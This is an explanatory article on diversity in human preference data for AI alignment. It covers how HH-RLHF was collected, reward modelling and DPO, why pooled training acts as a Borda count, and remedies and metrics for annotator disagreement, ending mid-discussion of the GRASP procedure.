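# Diversity in human feedback data for AI alignment: why it matters, how it is measured and how to collect it

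## How human feedback becomes training data

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a "document generator", which continues whatever text it receives and reproduces the biases of its sources. A second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Most post-training methods use human feedback. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developers train the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. The general aim is alignment, which means steering an AI system's behaviour towards a set of preferences or values.

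People prefer different answers, so a model trained on their choices depends on whom the developers asked, which requests those people saw, which answers they could choose from, and how the developers handled disagreement. Diversity in human feedback data means variety in any of these.

### One prompt, from question to label

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released HH-RLHF, an early and widely reused collection of such comparisons. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made the collection. The workers' instructions include an everyday example in which a cat owner who has just got a dog asks how to introduce the two so that they get along.

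A prompt is the request a person sends to the model. In HH-RLHF, the annotators who compared the model's responses also wrote the prompts. They were crowdworkers from two online labour platforms, MTurk and Upwork, and could chat with the model about anything they liked.

The model then generates candidate responses. The instructions give several plausible examples for the cat and dog. One is a friendly but unhelpful request for a fuller description of the pets. Another mentions a farm with three cats and two dogs and a son called Cody who knows all about the problem, which is false because a language model has no son. A third recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal and supports this bad advice with an invented statistic. Bai and colleagues' example of a great response advises introducing the animals slowly, giving each its own safe space, and seeing a professional if serious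 trouble starts. In practice, an annotator saw two candidates at a time. Suppose they were the slow introduction (A) and the shared meals (B).

The annotator marks a preference on an eight-level scale from strongly A to strongly B. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that an even number of levels rules out a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored each of the rest only as a win for one response. Each conversation continued from the winning response, so it typically yielded about four comparisons.

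Preference data records which of several responses to the same prompt a person judged better. The judgement is only relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

### From labels to a trained model

The classic route goes through a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. To fit those numbers to people's choices, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

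$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the slow introduction a score of 2.0 and the shared meals 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 82% of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference.

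Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of about 0.82, the penalty is about 0.20 when the annotator picked A and about 1.7 when the annotator picked B. Picking B also leads to a much larger correction, which moves the two scores closer together.

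Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Developers usually subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does not need a separate reward model. It uses the known result that, for any reward function, the model that best balances reward against drift is the starting model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward. Rearranging the equation for this model gives the reward that a trained model implies for a response. That reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's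 probability of the response to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating this term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

Developers can therefore train the language model on the pairs as if it were the reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the slow introduction (A) and halved that of the shared meals (B). The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This gives only a 53% probability that A is preferred, so training on this pair keeps raising the probability of A relative to B. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

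The two methods differ in which responses they use, and this matters for diversity. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, and the reward model must score them even though no annotator has seen them. DPO in its basic form uses only the response pairs already in the dataset. Neither method can learn a preference that no pair in the dataset reveals.

### Where variety enters and where it disappears

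HH-RLHF makes a good baseline because its design is simple at nearly every point where variety could have come in. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list it at 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt. (The rounded batch sizes that Bai and colleagues gave add up to about 162,000.)

The figure of 115 makes the annotator pool, the people whose judgements entered the data, look broader than it was. It matches the number of "general" workers who answered a demographic survey by Bai and colleagues, which also lists 28 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. When Bai and colleagues looked for their most prolific workers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held to the end, those 20 made nearly 7,000 comparisons each on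 average. The MTurk workers were all based in the United States, and 94 of the 115 general workers described themselves as white. Bai and colleagues had also tried international workers, but stopped using them after spot-checks suggested lower quality, though they did not study this systematically.

Bai and colleagues did more to encourage variety in the prompts. They chose their select workers mainly for the sophistication and variation of their conversations, and they discouraged repetition. For the reinforcement-learning stage, they added 369,000 prompts written by a language model to 137,000 from the dataset. But the person who wrote a prompt was also the only one to judge the answers to it. When two annotators show different patterns of judgment, the data therefore can't show whether they had different tastes or just talked about different things.

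Annotators, however they are chosen, can only compare the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only offers secular replies, comparisons can't reveal this difference. The harmlessness data in HH-RLHF has a similar gap. Annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, so the conversations became more harmful as they continued. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the opening turn, the data gave their models no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. They recommended that others ask annotators to pick the better response instead.

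Each item received one label, and single labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on around 63% of about 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A single label also doesn't show why an annotator made a surprising choice. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reread part of the dataset for *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and found a conversation about dating in which the user calls board games a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The annotator had chosen a reply that stayed with board games over one that suggested other outings. Yeh and colleagues class this as a clear mistake. It may be one, but "any others" could also mean other board games, and labels from two more annotators would have helped to settle it. The later HelpSteer2 dataset has three to five annotators for each pair, according to *Diverging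 Preferences* (2024).

The last step is aggregation, which combines different people's judgements into one training signal. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight, discarded the recorded strength of preference, and fitted one score for everybody. This can make a minority's consistent preferences look like occasional mistakes by the majority. Nobody can separate the judgements by person later, because each line of the preference data contains only a "chosen" text and a "rejected" text, according to Anthropic's description of the files, and nothing about who chose. The same repository includes a separate dataset of attacks on the models that gives each attacker an arbitrary identifier, so keeping identifiers was evidently feasible. Data that keeps each person's judgement together with such an identifier is called disaggregated. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a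 disaggregated dataset collected from 1,500 people, in which each rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile.

### What it means to optimise diversity

How much variety in feedback helps depends on the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the data should represent, and on what the model is for. A firm building an assistant for Brazilian pet owners gains from feedback by Brazilian pet owners who disagree with each other, but little from comparisons of legal summaries in French. A general chatbot with users in a hundred countries might benefit from both. A tenth annotator adds almost nothing when a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics.

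Recruiting a wider pool of people does not make up for asking them the wrong question. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or take value-laden decisions out of their hands. If the aim is to serve people's long-term interests, asking a more varied group for the same quick reaction may only reproduce the problem.

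*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human comparison costs about $1.30, a low-end figure that covers only the annotator's labour. At that price, $13,000 buys 10,000 comparisons, enough to collect one opinion on each of 10,000 prompts or ten opinions on each of 1,000. The second plan shows how people disagree about each prompt, but it covers only a tenth as many prompts. Professional collection costs far more, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small.

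Developers divide a fixed budget among prompts, candidate responses, people and repeated labels, whether or not they describe this as a trade-off. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's team asked annotators for a simple choice between two responses mainly to maximise the diversity of its prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) held the number of annotations fixed and compared using many prompts with two ranked responses each to using half as many prompts with four. Zhang and colleagues mixed the approaches in their dataset of 233,319 comparisons, where 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators. Optimising diversity means choosing the division that lets the trained model serve the target population as well as possible in its intended use.

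### Diverse data and diverse outputs

Variety in the data is different from variety in a trained model's outputs, which is how much its answers differ when it receives the same prompt many times. Varied data does not guarantee varied outputs, and outputs do not always need to vary. Thousands of dissimilar pet owners might agree on the slow introduction, and a model that always recommended it would serve them well. But one fixed reply to messages like the grieving user's will suit some people and feel wrong to others.

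Bai and colleagues observed that models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning typically have much narrower output distributions. The penalty for drifting from the original model is partly meant to prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues credit it with preserving variety and keeping the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Bai and colleagues set its weight so low, at 0.001, that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

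When a model's responses lack variety, using them as the candidates for the next round of feedback limits the new data. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly every week and gave annotators the new versions, but worried that the shrinking range of responses would limit the data they collected. They partly addressed this by deploying several versions at once, from different points in training.

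### Human and AI feedback in 2026

Developers now use judgements by language models alongside human comparisons. An early example was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback but kept human labels for helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that post-training often includes synthetic data generated from written principles, and that human feedback still plays a central role. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

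The main argument for AI feedback is that it is cheaper than human feedback. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled synthetic helpfulness comparisons for about one cent each, roughly 130 times less than they estimated human comparisons would cost. They then trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on synthetic or human data bought with equal budgets, first on the chosen responses and then with DPO. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarisation. Splitting a budget between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

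These results are strong evidence about cost but weak evidence about representation, because a language model judged the contest and the outcome was an average win rate, which cannot show whose preferences the winning model satisfies. The gains from synthetic data also levelled off within a few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this happened because every example came from one small generator and one judge, so each further example added less new information. One attempt to get around that limit is to prompt a language model to answer as particular people would.

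## How training combines the judgements of people who disagree

Fitting one reward model to many people's choices merges their judgements, even if the developers never chose a rule for doing so. Suppose that, for one prompt, 60% of annotators choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, the other 40% choose A with probability 0.2, and the dataset does not record who made each choice. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 in A's favour. Fitting each group separately would give gaps of 2.20 and −1.39, so the pooled model represents a mild preference for A that neither group holds.

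The pooled gap also differs from the size-weighted average of the groups' gaps, which is 0.76. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens towards its ends, so a strong preference moves the win rate by less than its strength would suggest. The difference between the two gaps matters when the make-up of the pool changes. The pooled preference flips to B once the first group falls below 43% of the annotators, even if nobody changes their mind, whereas the average gap would favour A until that group fell below 39%.

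A single score also predicts these annotators badly. The best single score has an average training penalty of 0.66 per comparison, hardly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, while a model given each annotator's group would average 0.40. More comparisons from the same anonymous pool can't close that gap.

When a reward model trained on pooled judgements scores two answers equally, everyone may find them equally good, or half the pool may strongly prefer each. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. Taken literally, this is too strong, because full agreement that one answer is better produces a large gap between the scores, while an even split produces none. DPO has the same problem as pooled reward models because, as *A Survey of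 Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one without adding any theory of whose preferences count.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

With two responses, the pooled winner is the one that won most of the comparisons, but with three or more, it can lose most of its direct comparisons with another response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. This follows because, at the best fit, each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score always means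 more predicted wins.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward, though most annotators put A first. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so the reward model would predict that 63% of annotators choose B over A, when only 45% do. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the other options head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select the Condorcet winner among the known faults that reward models inherit from Borda count.

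Nobody ranks C first, but including it makes B the winner because B beats C every time. If the developers remove C, A wins by 55 to 45. A also has the highest average win rate if they keep C but show it less often, so that it makes up less than a tenth of the draws when both members of each pair are drawn independently. The choice of which responses to show annotators can therefore change whose favourite the model learns.

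Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooled training gives people this incentive.

Borda count at least preserves unanimous preferences, because a response that everyone ranks above another has the higher average win rate. Restricting the form of the reward model can break this guarantee. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows this for linear reward models, which score a response as a weighted sum of its features. The best-fitting linear model can rank one response below another even when every annotator preferred the first. A rule based on Copeland's method, which counts how many others each response beats by a majority, avoids this problem.

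Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled training ranks responses by their average utility (how much people value them) if individual departures from the average resemble independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Problems arise when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

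### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large such losses can get. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model that a training method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of the average utility they could have had. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. These models share a sharpness *s*, which controls how reliably people choose what they value more.

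Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a tenth of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at about 0.05. Let *s* be 4.6, at which a person comparing their most and least valued responses picks the wrong one 1% of the time. The few strong preferences for A then balance the many weak ones against it, and every comparison splits evenly. Nothing in the win rates marks A out, yet its average utility is 0.1 and that of each alternative is about 0.043. When each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

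$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

for every population and any number of responses. At a sharpness of 4.6 this is about 2.34.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. When *s* is high, reinforcement learning with a pooled reward model and DPO both have at least about twice as much distortion if the model may move freely away from its starting point. When developers limit that movement, as they usually do, their distortion can grow exponentially with *s*.

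The worst cases arise when annotators mostly judged responses that the final model will rarely write. Suppose nearly every comparison is between a popular response, C, and either A or B. The scores of A and B then depend on how each fared against C, so whichever of the two is less valuable to people can score higher. If the starting model almost never writes C, training mainly shifts the model towards A or B, based on those misleading scores.

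Distortion measures the worst case, so these figures do not show how much a typical chatbot loses. Still, they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot always help, because a choice alone reveals little about how much a person cares. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests also recording how long each annotator takes to choose. On synthetic data and on real choices between earlier and later rewards, using response times removed a bias that remained in estimates based only on choices.

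### Remedies that work on anonymous data

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy gives each response a distribution of scores in place of a single number. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread signals that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects how people judge the response. Training needs no annotator identifiers.

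They tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, without giving the reward model the instruction behind each label. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data alone. For a model trained on both, the share fell to 53%, which shows that the labels followed different instructions.

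The spread can also be used to make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean, which penalises responses that people judge very differently. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Cautious scoring reduced this to 20%, or 13% with a more flexible distribution, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

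That experiment, though, mixed two known instructions rather than two groups of people. Cautious scoring would also penalize any answer that some users love and others dislike, such as a faith-based reply to someone who is grieving. And the formula treats an annotator's scores for A and B as unrelated, so it can flag a divisive response but can't show what the people who dislike it would prefer.

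A mixture model tries to find that out by learning several reward functions at once. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, write the probability of a choice on prompt *x* as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big)$$

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, each r_k is a separate reward function, and the weights w_k(x) vary with the prompt and add up to one. In the opening example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on gaps of 2.20 and −1.39 reproduce the 62% win rate. A single reward function with a gap of 0.49 reproduces it too, so we can't tell from one anonymous pair whether there is one reward function or a mixture. To separate the reward functions, we have to use patterns across many prompts and limit the form the functions can take. Repeated labels from the same person would be much more direct evidence.

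MiCRo also needs no identifiers, but a second stage uses about 50 examples per preference type, with the user's wishes stated alongside the prompt, to teach the system which reward functions to favour. On HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 0.763 with a single reward function to 0.783. On RPR, a dataset whose pairs come with a stated criterion such as clarity or humour, it rose from 0.659 to 0.822. When Shen and colleagues trained on one of two other datasets and tested on RPR, the gain shrank to between one and four percentage points.

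These results are weaker evidence about people than they first appear, because the "subpopulations" in the test were attributes of a response, such as correctness and verbosity, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues built the training data by turning ratings on each attribute into preference pairs and dropping the pairs on which all the attributes agreed. It is still unknown whether the method would separate, say, religious from secular annotators in an ordinary anonymous dataset.

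Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, modify DPO to allow for differences in how strongly people hold a preference. MixDPO replaces DPO's constant β with a distribution of values, which it learns during training:

$$\text{loss}=-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

Δ is the log-probability ratio of the trained model to the starting model for the chosen response, minus the same ratio for the rejected response. This requires no identifiers or demographic labels and increases training time by 2% to 10%.

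On PRISM, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO beat a baseline without preference training 51.1% of the time, according to an AI judge. MixDPO raised this to 59.6% with a log-normal distribution of strengths and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. A second, smaller model gained only about three points. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version cut the larger model's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while the log-normal version raised it by about two points. The method's benefit evidently depends on the dataset and on the choice of distribution, which developers would have to test.

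MixDPO also can't represent opposite preferences. Both distributions allow only positive values of β, so in the model all raters rank the two responses in the same order and differ only in how strongly they prefer one to the other. No positive β can turn a gap of 2.20 into one of −1.39. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared notion of quality, and leave disagreement about what quality is to future work.

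### Remedies that use annotators' identities

If the dataset records which judgements came from the same person, developers can look for groups directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models. They assign each annotator to the one that best explains all of that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups settle. This takes an identifier for each person but no demographic information. The language model then trains on

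$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

Each training step raises the reward of whichever group *u* is currently worst off, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed the problem with a single reward model, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers in each group, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

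They then compared trained models on three such pairs of groups. After single-reward training on the ten-to-one data, responses beat the original model's only 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF reached 56% to 60%, and also did slightly better for the majority. But this comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, because its training users were evenly split between the groups. When single-reward training also used evenly split data, MaxMin-RLHF's gain for the same groups was two to eight points, measured on 50 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

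The objective also requires comparing scores between groups, and the annotators' choices can't determine how to do this. Only differences in score affect the predictions, so raising all of one group's scores equally would fit the data just as well, but could make the other group permanently the worst off. Developers must therefore decide how to compare the groups. If they set the score of each group's less preferred response to zero in the opening example and ignore the drift penalty, the max–min solution gives A 39% of the time and B 61%, even though 60% of annotators favour A. A's supporters gain more each time they get their preferred response, so they need it less often for the two groups' average scores to be equal.

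The minimum also doesn't depend on group size, so a tiny cluster, or one made up of careless annotators, can direct the training of the whole model. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

A system that knows something about its users can give different users different mixes of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a model that adjusts its responses to each user's group memberships. The groups can overlap, and the method matches the best possible distortion guarantee for all of them at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.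 The method takes only one comparison from each person, so it doesn't have to link judgements across time. However, developers must choose the groups in advance and know which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) separates learning people's preferences from resolving their disagreements. It builds a personal reward model for each annotator from a few shared components, then combines the resulting rankings with an explicit voting rule. Developers can change the rule without retraining the rest of the system. The method needs data that identifies which annotator made each judgement, so it can use PRISM but not HH-RLHF.

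### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods start from comparisons in which annotators are asked to choose the better response, even when they would be happy with either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what this leaves out. It opens with the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a dataset that keeps only the most popular one treats the other as worse.

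In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI responses to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants marked each response separately as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three participants accepted them. Keeping only one winner per prompt changed the apparent ranking a great deal. The response in the third position was the sole winner on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

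The 79% figure shows that participants found most of the responses acceptable, but it gives little evidence that they agreed on particular alternatives. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have reached the same mark. Their written reasons are better evidence of agreement. On the question of whether a private company should use Malay, the top response took a practical business view. Two of the three participants also accepted a response that weighed national identity against workplace norms, and valued it for explaining that tension.

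Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a trained one might give two equally popular answers nearly equal scores. Later training can still turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the language model gives each answer. Chua and colleagues point out that recruiting a more varied group of people would not prevent this if developers then average their judgements.

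### Every rule is a choice about whose preferences count

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is a way of making such a decision, not just an estimation problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* goes further and treats every preference-learning objective as an implicit decision rule.

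The 55/45 example shows why no technical fact can settle which rule is right. Majority rule picks A, while Borda count picks B. A rule that protects whoever is worst off, judged by rank, also picks B, because 45% of the pool ranks A last and nobody ranks B below second. A developer who picks A gives priority to the larger group's first choice, while one who picks B gives priority to avoiding an outcome that many people like least, and both positions are reasonable. Developers who use the default training method have picked B without discussing the choice.

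Social choice theory offers a way to state such priorities precisely and to check whether a method meets them. It fits language models imperfectly, because an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a model can write an endless variety of responses and changes as the data comes in. Even a short list may have no clear winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes giving each user what that user prefers instead of combining everyone's judgements. This makes good sense for tone, length or the reply to a grieving user, but it is much harder to defend where an answer is wrong or could hurt someone else. If 40% of annotators prefer the answer suggesting shared meals for the cat and dog because of its invented statistic, they have made a mistake, and a reward model that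 learned this preference would serve them badly. Disagreement of this kind is noise, which combining many judgements helps to remove.

The main argument for a shared standard on safety is that the harm can fall on people other than the user. A user who asks for help hurting somebody may be satisfied with the answer, and a max–min rule would count a group of such users as the worst off as long as the model refused them. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shen and colleagues, whose method is designed to serve different preferences, recommend checking every learned reward function against safety datasets and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to the responses annotators rejected.

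People also disagree about what is harmful, so somebody still has to choose the standard, and a narrow group of annotators may choose one that reflects only their own views. But a single standard can allow more than one answer. Under a shared standard of accuracy, both 1957 and 1963 would be acceptable dates for Malaysian independence, each with its explanation, and 1975 would be wrong however many annotators preferred it.

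## Measuring the diversity of annotators, prompts and responses

People who call a feedback dataset diverse may mean that its annotators come from many backgrounds (composition), that they judge the same items differently (disagreement), or that its prompts and responses cover many subjects and styles (coverage). None of these guarantees another. Annotators from fifty countries will almost all agree on which of two answers gives the right boiling point of water, while twenty students from one university course may split evenly over which of two jokes is funnier. If a single annotator labeled a million prompts on every subject, the dataset would have broad coverage but represent only one person's background, and nobody could measure disagreement.

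### Who is in the pool

Composition is the easiest to measure, because developers can simply count. They can list the share of annotators in each group and compare it with the target population. To reduce the shares to one number, ecologists calculate their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and raise *e* to that power. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe the result as the effective number of species. Five equally common species give 5, and the figure falls towards 1 as one species takes over.

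The same calculation can show how concentrated the labelling work was. The published number of annotators for HH-RLHF is 115. If 20 of them did 80% of the work, the effective number of annotators would be only about 45, even if the work was spread evenly within each of the two groups. But an effective number doesn't reflect which groups are represented. It is the same for a pool drawn equally from five districts of London as for one drawn equally from five continents, so it can't replace the comparison with the target population.

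### How much annotators disagree

The percentage of items on which two people agree is misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, meaning how often two annotators give the same item different labels. D_e is the expected disagreement, meaning how often two labels would differ if the labels had nothing to do with the items. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha also works when some labels are missing or some annotators labeled more items than others, as is normal in crowdsourced data.

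Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of items. If half of all labels are "safe" and half "unsafe", random labels would differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. If 90% of labels are "safe", random labels would differ only 18% of the time, and alpha drops to 1 − 0.15/0.18 = 0.17. In the second case, the annotators agree mostly because they both label most items "safe".

Researchers often want alpha to be at least 0.6 before they trust a dataset. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) argue that a fixed threshold is unreasonable when a varied crowd answers subjective questions. They report typical agreement of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for tests of users' satisfaction or preferences. A developer who insisted on 0.6 would have to reject most preference data or narrow the pool of annotators until its members agreed.

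Alpha gives one figure for a whole dataset. Developers can find out which items annotators disagree about by calculating the entropy of the labels on each item, using the formula above with the share of annotators who chose each label. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two options. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting a measure of spread like this together with an agreement coefficient.

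Entropy can measure disagreement only when each item has several labels. With a single label it is always 0, so HH-RLHF, which has one label per item, would appear to show perfect agreement. With three annotators and two options, it can only be 0 for a unanimous vote or 0.64 for a two-to-one split.

Entropy and alpha depend only on how many people chose each label, so they don't show whether the same people keep taking the same side. If annotators split 50–50 on each of a hundred prompts, each measure has the same value whether the pool contains two fixed camps or the halves change with every prompt. To tell these situations apart, developers need disaggregated data and a measure that compares people or groups.

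### Comparing one group with another

Cross-replication reliability, which Wong and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula as alpha but takes one label in each pair from each of two groups. For example, Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 37% of items, and random choices would have differed on 50%, so the cross-replication reliability was about 1 − 0.37/0.50 = 0.26.

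A low figure can mean that the groups see things differently, or that each group is too inconsistent to agree with anybody, including itself. Wong and colleagues therefore divide the cross-replication reliability by the geometric mean of the two groups' own reliabilities:

$$\text{normalised reliability}=\frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\alpha_X\,\alpha_Y}}$$

The normalised value approximates the correlation between the two groups' average ratings after removing the effect of noise. If each group has an alpha of 0.25 and agreement between the groups is also 0.25, the normalised value is 1. The individual labels are noisy, but swapping one group for the other would make no difference on average. If agreement between the groups is 0.15, the normalised value is 0.6, and the groups probably hold different views. Wong and colleagues calculated this value for groups in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala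 Lumpur, using four million judgements of facial expressions.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned these ingredients into a procedure for finding groups with a distinctive perspective. They calculate in-group cohesion, which is how much a group's members agree with each other, and cross-group cohesion, which is how much they agree with everyone else. The ratio is the group association index:

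$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{in-group cohesion}}{\text{cross-group cohesion}}$$

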